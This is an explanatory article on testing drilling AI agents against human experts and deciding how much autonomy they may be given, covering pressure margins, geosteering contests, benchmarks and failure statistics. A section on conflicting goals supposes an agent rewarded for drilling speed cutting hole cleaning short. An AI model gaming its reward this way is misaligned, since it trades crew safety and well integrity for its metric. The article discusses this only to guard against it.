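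Even routine steps involve choices like this. Mud gels when it stands still, so restarting the pumps can cause a pressure surge. The driller can bring the pumps up in stages, or rotate the pipe to help break the gel, but may then have to stop the rotation to measure the bit's position. *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* describes work at this level of detail as "closer to handcrafting than to plant manufacturing", because the right procedure changes with the state of the hole.

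Goals can also conflict. Researchers at DigiWells, a Norwegian research centre led by NORCE, simulated a horizontal North Sea well in which the pipe kept catching on cuttings as the crew pulled it out. DigiWells' *Annual Report 2024* says that cleaning the hole for longer reduced the number of these incidents and saved time overall. An agent rewarded for metres drilled per hour would have an incentive to cut the cleaning short.

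Software from several suppliers adds to the complexity. In NORCE's *Many potential usages for AI techniques from drilling*, Rodica Mihai, who leads the centre's work on automation, describes drilling as a fragmented process in which many suppliers have to work together. For instance, an agent that optimises drilling speed may get its safe limits from another company's program. If that program fails or someone replaces it during the job, checks made beforehand won't reveal the problem. DigiWells is developing a monitor that continuously checks whether each program is running and supplying the data that others need, but says synchronisation and cybersecurity are among the unsolved problems.

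JPT describes a drillship where an AI-driven drilling system exchanged control with two other automation systems in a closed loop, so integration can work. The complexity grade should still cover every program the agent depends on, including any that might assess the same situation differently. Havtil raises such differences as a problem for the people supervising.

### Uncertainty

Nobody knows the pressure in a rock layer for certain before drilling into it. Havtil's *Pore pressure uncertainty and communication* treats this uncertainty, and poor communication about it, as causes of well control incidents. According to JPT's *Study highlights link between pore pressure uncertainty and well control incidents*, it recommends that operators share data on where production has lowered underground pressure or injection has raised it. The report also offers a checklist for telling the drilling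 team how uncertain the estimates are. An agent needs that information too, because if the well plan gives it a single pore pressure with no range, it has no basis for being more careful where the estimate is poor.

Information from the bottom of the well arrives slowly because most wells use mud-pulse telemetry, in which a valve near the bit creates pressure pulses that travel up through the mud. Rates have reached more than 20 bits per second at depths shallower than 20,000 feet (about 6,100 metres), and just over 3 bits per second beyond 36,000 feet, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Mud-pulse telemetry sees step-change improvement with oscillating shear valves*. At 3 bits per second, a single 12-bit pressure reading takes four seconds, and the same channel also carries measurements of direction and rock type. The pulses need moving mud, so live readings stop when the pumps stop. Wired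 drill pipe is thousands of times faster, but it is less common, and its sensors cover only a few points along the well.

When telemetry is slow, the software has to rely on indirect signs. NORCE's drilling system monitors pump pressure at the surface to detect blockages in the annulus, because downhole readings might arrive too late. But a blockage inside the drill pipe, which does no harm to the rock, can trigger the same response.

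Some effects of an action are also slow to appear. A long drill string stretches, so the top may move some distance before the bit moves. In the Oklahoma accident, evidence of gas took an hour to reach the surface. An agent that changed the pump rate and checked the returning mud a minute later could wrongly conclude that the change had done no harm. A faulty sensor makes this worse, because the agent may have to wait for a slow response before it can tell a bad reading from a real change.

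### Making decisions about a well that nobody can see

The NORCE program described earlier searches for the plan with the lowest expected drilling time. *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* explains how the program does this without observing the well directly.

The program first reduces the condition of the well to seven numbers. Six of them come from three friction factors, for pipe sliding along the hole, pipe rotating in it, and mud flowing up the annulus. Rising friction often means that cuttings are building up. For each factor, the program tracks both the real value, which is hidden, and its own latest estimate. The seventh number is the depth of the hole. A full description would include the pressure, temperature and amount of cuttings at every depth, which would take too long to compute. Even with seven numbers, if each could take ten values there would be ten million combinations,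 and an eighth number would raise the total to a hundred million.

Next, the program estimates the hidden frictions. It gets a good measurement only at certain moments, such as during a friction test, when the rig lifts and lowers the pipe without rotating it and records the load. Between tests the estimate stays fixed while the real friction drifts. The program models the drift as a straight line with random noise:

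*μ*(*t*) = *a* + *b* · *t* + *ε*

Here *μ* is the friction, *t* is time, *a* and *b* come from fitting the line to recent measurements, and *ε* is the noise. The result is a bell curve of possible values for the current friction. The curve usually widens with time since the last test.

The program also needs to predict what each action would do. NORCE ran a detailed simulator of the same well with actions chosen at random, and recorded how much each action raised or lowered the frictions. Five days of computing produced ten simulated sections and about 100 examples of each type of action. That is enough to estimate an action's average effect and usual spread, but too few to learn much about an outcome that happens one time in a thousand.

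The earlier formula then gives the expected time for every action. The system stops an operation automatically when a reading rises too far above the expected value. A friction estimate that is too low makes the system stop for harmless readings, while one that is too high makes it react late, which gives a real blockage longer to get worse.

Finally, the program chooses the action with the lowest total cost, including the cost of everything likely to follow. In simplified form:

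*U*(*s*) = min over *a* of [ *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *U*(*s*′) ]

*U*(*s*) is the lowest expected cost of finishing the section from state *s*, *C*(*s*, *a*) is the cost of taking action *a* now, and *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the action leads to state *s*′. The program starts with rough values for *U* and recalculates them until they settle. The problem is a Markov decision process. The available actions are drilling at full pace or at one of four slower paces, moving the pipe up and down to clear cuttings, and running a friction test.

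In one comparison, NORCE gave the program two situations with the same average friction estimates but more uncertainty in the second. In the second, the program recommended a friction test first, although it has no separate rule for caution. A test takes time and can itself get the pipe stuck, but it makes the estimate more accurate, which lowers the expected cost of later incidents. The program can put a value on this benefit because the state it tracks includes its own estimate. *Decision-Driven Geosteering Under Uncertainty* (Djecta, Alyaev and colleagues, 2026) likewise bases steering decisions on a probability distribution over rock that the bit hasn't reached.

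The program can display the most probable sequence of actions to the end of the section, but the well will probably depart from that sequence at some point, and the program will then choose different actions. A supervisor's approval therefore has to cover the range of actions the program may choose from, not only the displayed plan.

### How NORCE tested the method

The first tests used a well simulator connected to an industrial drilling control system. The program drilled a simulated 300-metre section that ended at a depth of 1,300 metres and an inclination of 60 degrees. Cuttings caused little trouble in this well, and changes in annular friction barely affected the pump pressure. The examples therefore test how the program handles pipe friction, but provide almost no evidence about how it would handle a narrow pressure margin. *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* also acknowledges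 that real sensors would add noise.

By 2022 NORCE had tried the system on Ullrigg, a full-scale test rig in Stavanger. DigiWells' *Annual seminar 2022* (2022) mentions a video of the driller sitting with folded arms while the system made the decisions. According to DigiWells, difficult and unexpected situations arose from the first day, but the system recovered from every incident and drilled 500 metres. That is better evidence than a smooth run would have been, but 500 metres at one test centre is too little to estimate the rate of rare failures.

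The researchers concluded that the system needed more work before release, particularly on how it presents information to users. NORCE's *Autonomous drilling* also lists a way of explaining the system's decisions among the next steps. DigiWells planned to test its methods offshore with the Norwegian operator Aker BP in 2026. It has also built a simulator that runs a whole drilling plan many times with varied geology and incidents, and hopes to train drilling agents in it. A company could use the same kind of simulator to judge how hard an operation is before involving an agent, by checking how widely the results vary.

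### A pressure margin in numbers

A constructed example shows how much measurement can matter. A vertical well 3,000 metres deep is filled with mud of 1.50 specific gravity (sg), meaning 1.50 times the density of water. The pore pressure is equivalent to 1.46 sg mud and the fracture pressure to 1.60 sg mud. Friction from pumping adds 25 bar at the bottom. A column of mud exerts a pressure, in bar, of about 0.0981 × density in sg × depth in metres.

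| Pressure at 3,000 m | Bar |
|---|---|
| Pore pressure | 429.7 |
| Mud with the pumps off | 441.5 |
| Mud while circulating | 466.5 |
| Fracture pressure | 470.9 |

The mud pressure is about 12 bar above the pore pressure with the pumps off, and only about 4.4 bar below the fracture pressure during circulation.

Suppose the error in the calculated well pressure is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 bar. Circulating already exceeds the fracture pressure if the true pressure is more than 4.4 bar above the calculated pressure, which has a chance of about 19%. With a standard deviation of 2.5 bar, the chance would be about 4%. These are not chances per minute, because an error in the assumed mud density, for example, could persist for the whole operation.

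A better model may not achieve the same reduction. Suppose that 3 bar of the error comes from simplifications in the model and 4 bar from conditions that nobody has measured, such as the exact density of the hot mud downhole. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is 5 bar. A perfect model would still leave the 4 bar from unmeasured conditions, and the chance of exceeding the fracture pressure would still be about 13%. A more capable AI agent working from the same surface readings would face the same limit. A pressure gauge near the bit measures the combined effect directly, so adding one can justify giving the agent more authority even when improving the model cannot.

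Models can still infer a lot from surface data. *Boundary Control and Estimation for Under-Balanced Drilling with Uncertain Reservoir Parameters* (2021) deals with wells in which the crew deliberately keeps the well pressure below the pore pressure. In simulations of wells 1,000 and 2,500 metres deep, a controller using only surface measurements stabilised the downhole pressure despite uncertainty about the reservoir. But the design can also use a downhole reading, taken about once an hour, to correct the remaining errors from this uncertainty.

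Better surface instruments could also help. An error of 0.01 sg in the mud density changes the calculated pressure in the example by about 3 bar, two-thirds of the circulating margin. NORCE is developing a sensor that measures a small stream of mud at three pressures and three temperatures, so that a model can calculate the mud's density downhole more accurately. DigiWells expects this to let crews work closer to the pressure limits without more risk.

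The 4% figure assumes that the new gauge confirms the original estimate, but the gauge might instead show that the margin has already gone. The figure also assumes that the fracture pressure is known exactly. If the fracture pressure is uncertain by 0.02 sg, or about 6 bar, the chance of exceeding it is about 24% even with the better gauge.

The company would then also need to test the rock. OE Digital's *Understanding pore pressure* describes a test in which the crew keeps the mud circulating, raises the pressure from the surface, and watches the return flow for a small loss. Because circulation continues, the downhole gauge can report the pressure at which the loss began. The crew can test the pore pressure similarly, by lowering the pressure until a tiny influx appears.

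An agent without better measurements can compensate by working more cautiously. If it pumped more slowly and reduced the friction from 25 to 20 bar, the circulating margin would grow to 9.4 bar and the chance of exceeding the fracture pressure would fall from 19% to about 3%, but the slower mud would carry out fewer cuttings.

### Risk

Risk combines the likelihood of a bad outcome with its severity, and the company should record the two separately before combining them. In the same well, for example, reducing the mud density from 1.50 to 1.49 sg would lower the chance of exceeding the fracture pressure from 19% to about 7%. But if the error stays at 5 bar, it would also raise the chance of the mud pressure falling below the pore pressure when the pumps stop, from about 1% to about 4%. An agent that compared only the percentages would choose the lighter mud, but a driller might well refuse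 because a kick is usually more dangerous than lost circulation.

Expressing every outcome as lost time can hide severity in the same way. For example, an action might have a 1% chance of causing stuck pipe, which would delay drilling by 100 hours, and a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a blowout, which would delay it by 10,000 hours. The expected losses are one hour for the stuck pipe and a tenth of an hour for the blowout. A program that minimises drilling time would therefore give the stuck pipe ten times as much weight, although only the blowout is likely to kill anyone. The company should set separate limits on the risk of the most severe outcomes, which the program may not exceed however much time it would save.

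Severity also depends on whether anyone can undo the result. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent, whose changes people can usually reverse, with an agent that sends commands to a chemical process. On a rig, reversing a setting does not necessarily reverse its effect. An agent can return the pumps to their earlier rate in seconds, but rock that has cracked may not regain its strength.

### A process unit for comparison

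A distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, can be as dangerous as a well and is much easier to observe. Suppose a column runs at 10 bar, its relief valve opens at 11.5 bar, and three transmitters each measure the pressure every second with an error of 0.1 bar. The margin of 1.5 bar is 15 times the error, whereas in the constructed well the circulating margin is slightly smaller than the error. The controller can use the middle of the three readings, so one faulty transmitter has little effect. Engineers also know the strength of the steel vessel from its design and inspections, while drillers must estimate the strength of the rock.

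The column is still complex, because heat from one unit may drive another and a small change can spread through the plant. Even with good instruments, three transmitters on the same blocked connection can fail together, and operators may wait hours for a laboratory to analyse the product. During start-up, temperatures and flows pass through conditions in which the usual models are less reliable.

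During steady operation, the company could reasonably grade the column low for uncertainty, medium for complexity and high for severity. It might let an agent make small pressure adjustments there but not in the well, even though a major leak from the column could be just as deadly. It should grade start-up separately.

### A grading sheet

The thresholds below are examples, and a company should set stricter ones for any limit whose breach could quickly injure people. "Likelihood" means the chance of crossing a safe limit at some point during the operation.

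| Grade | Low | Medium | High | Ways to lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | One setting, one goal, one supplier's software | Several settings that affect each other | Conflicting goals, or dependence on other suppliers' programs | Give the agent fewer settings; rank the goals |
| Uncertainty | Several independent sensors measure the key quantity within seconds | One direct reading, or a delayed one | Software infers the key quantity, or the safe limit is a rough estimate | Add a sensor; test the limit |
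| Severity | Lost time | Lost equipment or a lost section of hole | Injury, blowout or major release | Add a barrier; avoid irreversible steps |
| Likelihood | Below 1% | 1% to 10% | Above 10% | Widen the margin; reduce the measurement error |

The company would grade control of the pump rate in the constructed well as medium in complexity and high in uncertainty, severity and likelihood. A downhole gauge and a successful test of the fracture pressure could lower uncertainty and likelihood to medium while mud is circulating. Severity would stay high because heavy losses can still lead to a kick. When the crew stops the pumps to add pipe, the live readings also stop, and uncertainty returns to high until circulation resumes.

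## Testing an agent against human experts

A company that has graded an operation knows roughly how much skill it requires, but must still find out whether the agent has that skill. The usual method is to give the agent and experienced people the same cases and compare what they do. Researchers have published two such comparisons for geosteering, and the software did well in both. However, the people worked under conditions quite unlike their jobs, and neither study provides much evidence about rare, dangerous failures.

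### Designing a fair comparison

The agent and the experts need the same information at each decision, which takes some care to arrange in a drilling test. A driller who sees the tanks gain volume can normally phone the mud engineer to ask whether someone is transferring mud, so a simulator test without a phone makes the driller look worse than on a normal shift. The test also flatters the agent if the simulator gives it the exact pore pressure.

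People should also have their usual software, since the realistic alternative to an agent is a driller who already has alarms and trend displays. A test that allows only two minutes per decision partly measures how people cope with being rushed. On Norway's Troll field, it took 13 minutes to calculate a new steering instruction, get the company representative's approval and pass it to the driller, according to JPT's *A Study Suggests Geosteers Often Miss the Target*. The company can run the cases once at the normal pace and once with no time limit to separate speed from judgement.

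Someone other than the agent's developers should choose the cases and keep them out of the agent's training data. The experts should be people who currently do the job. Before the test, the company should set the scoring rule and the grounds for excluding any participant, because either can change the ranking.

Testers need to run the agent on each case repeatedly. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, the ability to succeed consistently across repeated trials. They also note that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording. A tester could reorder the paragraphs of a daily report or change its units, then check that the recommendation stays the same. Human experts can't repeat a case hundreds of times, but giving them even one case again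 in disguise shows how consistent they are.

Outcomes alone are a poor measure of judgement when luck plays a large part. Suppose one steering choice has a 70% chance of gaining 100 points and a 30% chance of losing 50, while the other gains 40 points for certain. The first is worth 55 points on average, so someone who takes it and loses 50 has still made a good decision. To score the decision, assessors can stop the case at the point of decision, record what the person or agent knew, and judge the options before anyone reveals the outcome. They would also catch an agent that ignored a tank gain without checking the records and avoided trouble only because the gain was a harmless transfer.

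### The 2019 geosteering contest

*An interactive sequential-decision benchmark from geosteering* (Alyaev, Bratvold and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest at a 2019 workshop in Stavanger. Of the 75 attendees, 55 took part in all three scoring rounds, which lasted about six minutes each. Thirty entries qualified for the results, and one of them, an algorithm called DSS-1, beat 28 of the 29 people.

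Contestants steered a simulated well through alternating layers of shale and sand. In each round, they made up to 14 decisions, each time choosing the angle of the next length of well or stopping. Each metre in a sand layer earned them points equal to the layer's thickness in metres, or double that in a strip between 0.5 and 1.5 metres below the layer's roof. Each metre drilled, in any layer, lost them 0.086 points. For example, ten metres in the best strip of a three-metre layer earned 60 points, minus 0.86 for drilling.

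The platform represented uncertainty about where the layers were with 120 realisations, which are alternative maps of the same rock. After each decision, a simulated tool took measurements up to 4.8 metres from the bit, and a statistical method called an ensemble Kalman filter adjusted the maps to fit those measurements. People saw the maps overlaid on a phone or computer and could check how any planned path would score across all 120. DSS-1 could access the same maps and scores through a data connection.

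For each possible next step, the algorithm calculated an average value over the maps:

value of step = (1/120) Σ [ *R*ⱼ + 0.9 · *B*ⱼ ]

*R*ⱼ is the score for the next segment if map *j* is correct, and *B*ⱼ is the best score the rest of the well could then achieve on that map. Because the algorithm finds the best remaining path separately for each map, it calculates as if the next step would reveal the geology completely. This overestimates future scores, and the factor of 0.9 compensates by giving later segments less weight.

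DSS-1 could need 100,000 path evaluations for one decision, which took a computer seconds. A person who used all 14 decisions had about 26 seconds for each. Software could therefore make fuller use of the same information, an advantage that would probably carry over to a rig. People also had only 15 minutes to practise on an unfamiliar interface, which is a less convincing reason to prefer the algorithm. In a survey afterwards, respondents rated the two displays that showed uncertainty least useful.

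The third round repeated the second, without revealing where the layers were, to test consistency. DSS-1 drilled an identical path because it always makes the same choice from the same inputs. Only two people stayed within half a metre of their own earlier path on average, and they scored relatively low. The people with the best scores bet early on one of the two sand layers. Someone guessing would have a one-in-eight chance of picking the better layer in all three rounds, so about four of the 30 entries could have done so by luck. Consistency helps a supervisor predict what the software will do, but DSS-1 would also repeat a mistake if given the same inputs.

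DSS-1 came first when ranked by position in each round, because nobody beat it more than once, but second when ranked by average percentage of the best possible score, behind a person who scored 92% in the first round.

The organisers excluded 25 of the 55 finishers because they never reached a sand layer or had software problems. Excluding people who missed the sand made the human field stronger, so the exclusions probably did not make the algorithm look better by comparison. JPT reports the result, from a related conference paper, as two of 54 professionals outperforming the algorithm.

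Alyaev and colleagues warn against applying the result to real wells, where they expected experts to do better than the algorithm because they could use knowledge it lacked. Interviews also showed that the competition led some people to take more risks than they would at work. Twenty-nine people make a reasonable comparison group, but the sample of wells was small, with only two different arrangements of rock across the three rounds. The organisers also generated the true layers from the same statistical distribution as the starting maps, so DSS-1 faced only the kinds of rock that its maps allowed for.

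### A robot in the Geosteering World Cup

Sergey Alyaev, who led the 2019 study, also built a robot for a contest run by the geosteering software company Rogii. He told JPT that his first attempt, also in 2019, "did horribly", although his approach had done well in another simulator.

A later robot did much better. In SPE paper 218444, Muhammad, Cheraghi and colleagues tested it in a synthetic environment modelled on Rogii's Geosteering World Cup. Across 1,000 simulations, it kept a median of 77.3% of the well in the reservoir, which placed it in the top 14% of human experts. It took about four seconds per decision.

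The robot combines two methods that Muhammad, Srivastava and colleagues had tried separately and together in *High-Precision Geosteering via Reinforcement Learning and Particle Filters* (2024). The first, a particle filter, starts with many guesses about where the well lies relative to the rock layers. For each guess, the filter uses data from a nearby well to predict the gamma-ray log, a record of the rock's natural radioactivity. It gives more weight to guesses that match the measurements, and periodically discards unlikely guesses and duplicates likely ones. The second, reinforcement learning, uses the surviving guesses to choose a steering action that balances immediate and later reward.

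The people and the robot were tested under different conditions. JPT describes the 2021 contest, and *Uncertainty-Aware Well Placement* (Djecta, Alyaev and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robot's test differed from it.

| | People in the 2021 contest | Robot, tested afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Two difficult wells based on real ones, with little advance information | Synthetic version of the contest, with noiseless measurements |
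| Time per decision | Two minutes | About four seconds |
| Attempts | One competition | 1,000 simulations |
| Published measure | 75% position in the target zone, 25% drilling speed | Percentage of the well in the reservoir |
| Motivation | No professional penalty for a poor result | Does not apply |

The noiseless measurements are the biggest problem. A particle filter compares predicted and measured logs, so clean measurements make it much easier to distinguish good guesses from bad ones. Djecta and colleagues call these conditions "idealistic" and conclude that the learning method works when the estimate of the geology is accurate, which is a narrower claim than that the robot steers better than most experts.

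The human contestants were also weaker as a group than the word "experts" suggests. Of the 329 contestants, 177 followed the original well plan without steering and scored around 30%. If the 14% figure refers to all 329, about 46 people did better than the robot's median run. If all 46 were among the 152 who steered, the robot would be in about the top 30% of that group. Stephen Clark, a Rogii adviser, suggested that some working geologists may have been supervising real rigs while competing. Contestants also had a reason to give up some reservoir contact for speed, so comparing contact alone might understate how well they did.

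The robot's best run beat every expert, but it was the best of 1,000 runs, while each person made a single attempt. The robot's median result is therefore a fairer comparison. If each run had only a 0.5% chance of beating the top contestant, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent runs would still be over 99%.

In 2025, Djecta and colleagues made the next test more realistic by connecting a new robot to an industrial simulator whose noise model the robot had no access to. They compared the new robot with the earlier design. In 2026, they compared three decision methods under identical simulated conditions. One used a fixed formula to estimate future value, another used standard reinforcement learning, and the third used a modified network that separates the value of a situation from the advantage of each action. The modified network had the highest median score and varied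 less between training runs than the standard one.

The 2026 study also scored how smoothly each method steered. It measured jerk, the rate at which the curvature of the path changes:

*j* = (*z*ₜ − 3*z*ₜ₋₁ + 3*z*ₜ₋₂ − *z*ₜ₋₃) / Δ*s*³

Here *z* is the vertical depth at successive points and Δ*s* is the distance between them. A straight or evenly curving path scores about zero, while repeated small corrections score higher. The modified network averaged 0.8, against 1.38 for standard reinforcement learning and 1.32 for the fixed formula. Similar-looking paths could come from quite different steering behaviour, which a score for the final position would not have shown. But both follow-up studies compared algorithms with each other, so the 14% result still has no human comparison under noisy conditions.

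### Where the results fall on a percentile scale

"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, grades AI by the share of skilled adults it outperforms. A system is Competent if it reaches at least the 50th percentile, Expert at the 90th, Virtuoso at the 99th, and Superhuman if it outperforms everyone. The top 14% corresponds to about the 86th percentile, so the robot would be Competent at this one task, four points short of Expert. If it ranked in the top 30% among only the people who actively steered, it would still be Competent.

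DSS-1 outperformed about 97% of the qualified people in 2019, which would make it Expert. But with only 29 people, each person accounts for more than three percentile points, so the contest could not have distinguished Expert from Virtuoso. The percentile also depends on the comparison group. A high capability rating only sets an upper limit on what the company may permit.

### Tests of language-model agents

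Evidence about language-model agents is thinner, and much of it concerns answering questions rather than making operating decisions. TADI, the system that checks drilling measurements against daily reports from the Volve field, comes with 130 test questions in six areas, including drilling phases, lost time and the causes of operational problems. Four of the questions are about well control events and three are about stuck pipe.

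The questions are a test waiting for someone to run it. Lu presents three worked cases but no accuracy score for the full set, and leaves scoring by human experts to future work. A table rates TADI's accuracy as high and simpler systems' as medium or low, but these ratings are expectations and not measurements. The paper also proposes an Evidence Grounding Score:

score = ⅓ (measurement + quotation + sections present / 6)

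An answer earns one point for including a number with a drilling unit, another for an attributed quotation from a daily report, and up to one more for having the six required sections. The score is the total divided by three. An answer that gives the wrong cause for a stuck pipe could still score 1.0 if it had a number, a quotation and all the headings. A short, correct answer of "the records are insufficient" would score close to zero. Lu presents the score as a check on whether answers cite evidence, not as a substitute for human judgement of correctness.

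TADI can misread drilling language because some of its problem categories rely on keywords. Lu gives the example of "kick off", which has nothing to do with a kick from the formation but could trigger the same label. An expert would notice this error immediately, but the grounding score would not reflect it.

*PetroBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 1,200 questions about drilling, production and reservoir engineering. The top three scored 72% to 74% overall. On true-or-false questions, where guessing would get about half right, the best score was 74.3%. Newer models would probably do better. The results compare the models only with one another, so they don't show whether a working drilling engineer would score above or below 74%.

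The closest test with a human baseline comes from maintenance. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) turned 118 expert-written rules into 6,690 multiple-choice questions about equipment such as boilers, chillers and air-handling units. Each question describes the sensor conditions that triggered a rule and asks which maintenance action does or doesn't fit. Nine practitioners averaged 45.0% on a small sample. The best of 29 models scored 73.6% on the benchmark, a category-balanced average.

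The two figures do not come from the same full set of questions, so the gap may not be as large as it looks. The low human score also raises doubts about what the questions measure. No practitioner answered 12 of the questions correctly, while leading models got 10 of those right. If all nine people had guessed independently among four options, the chance that at least one would be right on any given question is about 92%. The practitioners may have shared a mistaken belief, or the rules may reflect local knowledge that competent people elsewhere would not have. Before using such a test on a rig, a company should ask a second group of experts to check the answers that nobody in the first group chose.

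Other versions of the test exposed weaknesses in the models. Increasing the number of options to as many as ten lowered the leading model's score by 13.8 points. When the researchers inverted the conditions in the questions so that the original answer became wrong, the leading model still chose it 63% of the time. A comparable failure on a rig would be recommending the response to a kick when the tank readings show that the well is losing mud. Testers can look for this by reversing one important reading in each case and checking whether the agent changes its recommendation.

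Testers should also score an agent's choice of action separately from its diagnosis of the fault. *FailureSensorIQ* (2025) tests whether models know which sensor readings indicate which equipment failures, but not whether they can decide what to do. *OperAItor* (2026), a study of language-model agents in chemical plants, notes that an agent may diagnose a fault correctly and then recommend something that hastens a protective shutdown. It raises the question of how to judge such a recommendation before anyone carries it out. A second language model can review the recommendation without a process simulator, but it might share the first model's misunderstanding. For actions that could cause serious harm, testers should also simulate the consequences.

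### Why averages do not settle safety

An average score can almost completely hide a dangerous failure. Suppose an agent keeps 77% of each well in the reservoir, but in one run out of 1,000 it causes an accident and scores zero. The accident lowers its average by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the company has to count serious failures separately.

Even a perfect record leaves considerable uncertainty. If the true chance of failure is *p* per run, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

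(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. The last column of the table applies each limit to a well where the agent handles 200 pipe connections, counting each connection as one run.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 200 connections at that rate |
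|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 6% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2% |

The agent may be much safer than these limits, but the clean runs alone can't show that. One failure in 1,000 runs would raise the upper limit to about 0.47%. If the developers then fixed the fault, they would need new runs to support a claim about the revised agent, because the fix might have introduced another fault.

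The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. A thousand runs on ten simulated wells may provide far less information than a thousand runs on different wells, because a weakness that depends on a certain rock sequence will appear repeatedly or not at all. Statisticians estimate the effective number of runs as

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) · *r*)

where *m* is the number of runs per well and *r* is the correlation between results from the same well. With 100 runs on each of ten wells and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 runs are worth only about 20 independent ones. The upper limit after a perfect record would then be around 14% instead of 0.3%. De Silva and colleagues found the same problem in their maintenance test, where the 6,690 questions have an effective sample size of about 130 because so many come from the same rules.

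Drilling 30,000 real test wells is not feasible, but running 30,000 simulations is practical if the software is fast. At four seconds per decision, a run of 50 decisions takes a little over three minutes, so 100 computers could finish all the runs in less than a day.

Testers can also concentrate on the dangerous cases. Suppose one well section in 100 has a kick, and the company wants to show that the agent misses a kick in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sections. Only about 300 of 30,000 ordinary simulated sections would contain a kick, so simulating 300 kicks directly gives almost the same assurance. If the agent catches all 300, its chance of missing a kick is at most about 1%, and 1% of 1% is 1 in 10,000. The company still needs ordinary sections to count false alarms. It also needs good evidence that kicks occur in only one section in 100, because if they occurred in one in ten, the limit would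 rise to 1 in 1,000.

### Errors in the simulator

No number of simulations can reveal a failure caused by something the simulator leaves out. Suppose 2% of real wells contain a type of rock fault that the simulator cannot represent, and the agent makes a serious error in a quarter of those wells. Its real failure rate would be at least 0.5%, even if it made no serious errors in 30,000 simulations.

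This concern applies to both geosteering comparisons. In the 2019 contest, the true rock came from the same distribution that produced the maps, and the later robot had noiseless measurements. Geological faults were a major difficulty for people in the World Cup, and many contestants passed one without noticing. An agent trained and tested only on smooth layers would never have to deal with faults.

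Testing the agent on a second simulator, built by people who did not work on the agent, is a good start. Testers can also introduce errors deliberately, such as a pressure gauge that drifts by 5 bar or a report with the wrong mud density. If a small error causes a large drop in performance, the agent probably depends on features of the simulator that a real well will not have.

Recorded data from real wells avoid some of the simulator's simplifications, but they contain only the measurements that followed the crew's actual decisions. If the agent would have steered two metres higher, nobody knows exactly what its tools would have measured there. Replays are therefore better for testing whether an agent notices a problem than for testing a long series of actions. A company could stop the recording at each warning sign and ask the agent and the experts what they would do next.

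### Whether experts are the right standard

Beating experts is weak evidence of an agent's competence when the experts do badly. About half of the World Cup contestants scored 30% or less. Rocky Mottahedeh, the founder of a geosteering software company, told JPT that "anything less than three-fourths is a failure". The robot's median score of 77.3% is just above that threshold, but the median doesn't show how poor the worst runs were. An absolute target like Mottahedeh's would be more useful to the well's owner than a place in the top 14%.

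The contest may also have underestimated what good teams can do. Clark described companies whose geologists plan carefully and are still arguing about an interpretation at two in the morning. A fair standard for an important well might be such a team with its usual preparation time, rather than one person making a decision every two minutes. Experts also disagree, and some of the contest's top performers on one well did poorly on the next. One kept 90% of the well in the target zone but missed both faults. Treating a single expert's choices as the correct answers would make that person's habits and luck part of the standard.

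Mistakes that cause severe accidents are so rare that measuring their rate takes a very large number of trials, for experts as well as for the agent. Drillers cannot realistically work through 30,000 simulated kicks, so their rate of rare mistakes remains uncertain. Incident records help, but they often omit near misses and the number of times crews handled the same situation safely. The company should therefore judge the agent's severe failures against the risk limit it set when grading the operation, even if the agent appears to make fewer of them than people do.

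Comparing an agent with experts remains useful for frequent decisions with measurable results, such as steering or choosing a drilling speed. It can also show where people and software make different mistakes. If the agent misses faults that geologists notice, and geologists overlook slow trends that the agent detects, the two together may do better than either alone. The company can test this by adding a third group, in which experts see the agent's recommendation before deciding.

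## Deciding which decisions the agent may take alone

Test results set an upper limit on an agent's authority, and the risk of the work often justifies a lower one. In July 2026, ExxonMobil published a procedure for combining the two. It is a good starting point for a drilling company because it comes with two real deployments. But it assigns one autonomy level to a whole application, and a rig also needs a level for each important decision.

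### From capability to permission

Zheng and colleagues rate capability from C1 to C5 and permission from A1 to A5.

| | What the agent can do (C) | What people let it do (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns a result when called, like a pattern-recognition model | "Hands on": a person does the task and calls the agent for bounded steps |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide, as in predictive maintenance | "Instructions on": the agent recommends and people carry out every action |
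| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a task that a person defines | "Eyes on": the agent acts under supervision |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | "Mind on": people set goals and limits and handle exceptions, but don't approve steps |
| 5 | Runs a whole operation, monitoring itself and adapting | "Mind off": people set policies and the agent decides within them |

An agent's capability level caps its permitted autonomy level, so a C3 agent can have A3 at most. Reviewers assess capability first, then ask whether the risk at the highest level it allows is acceptable, given the possible harm, the safeguards, who is accountable and whether people can reverse what the agent does. If the risk is not acceptable, they move down a level and ask again. At A1 a person has full control, so the risk of most applications is acceptable there. If the risk is unacceptable even at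 A1, the company should not deploy the application until the developers have redesigned it.

Suppose a drilling contractor has a C4 agent that can plan and run a hole-cleaning operation. At A4, it would choose pump rates and pipe movements without anyone approving the steps. The reviewers might refuse to allow this because a blockage could raise the pressure enough to fracture the rock. They might accept A3, where the driller supervises, on a well with a wide pressure margin, but only A2 on a well with a narrow one. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to operate between A1 and A3.

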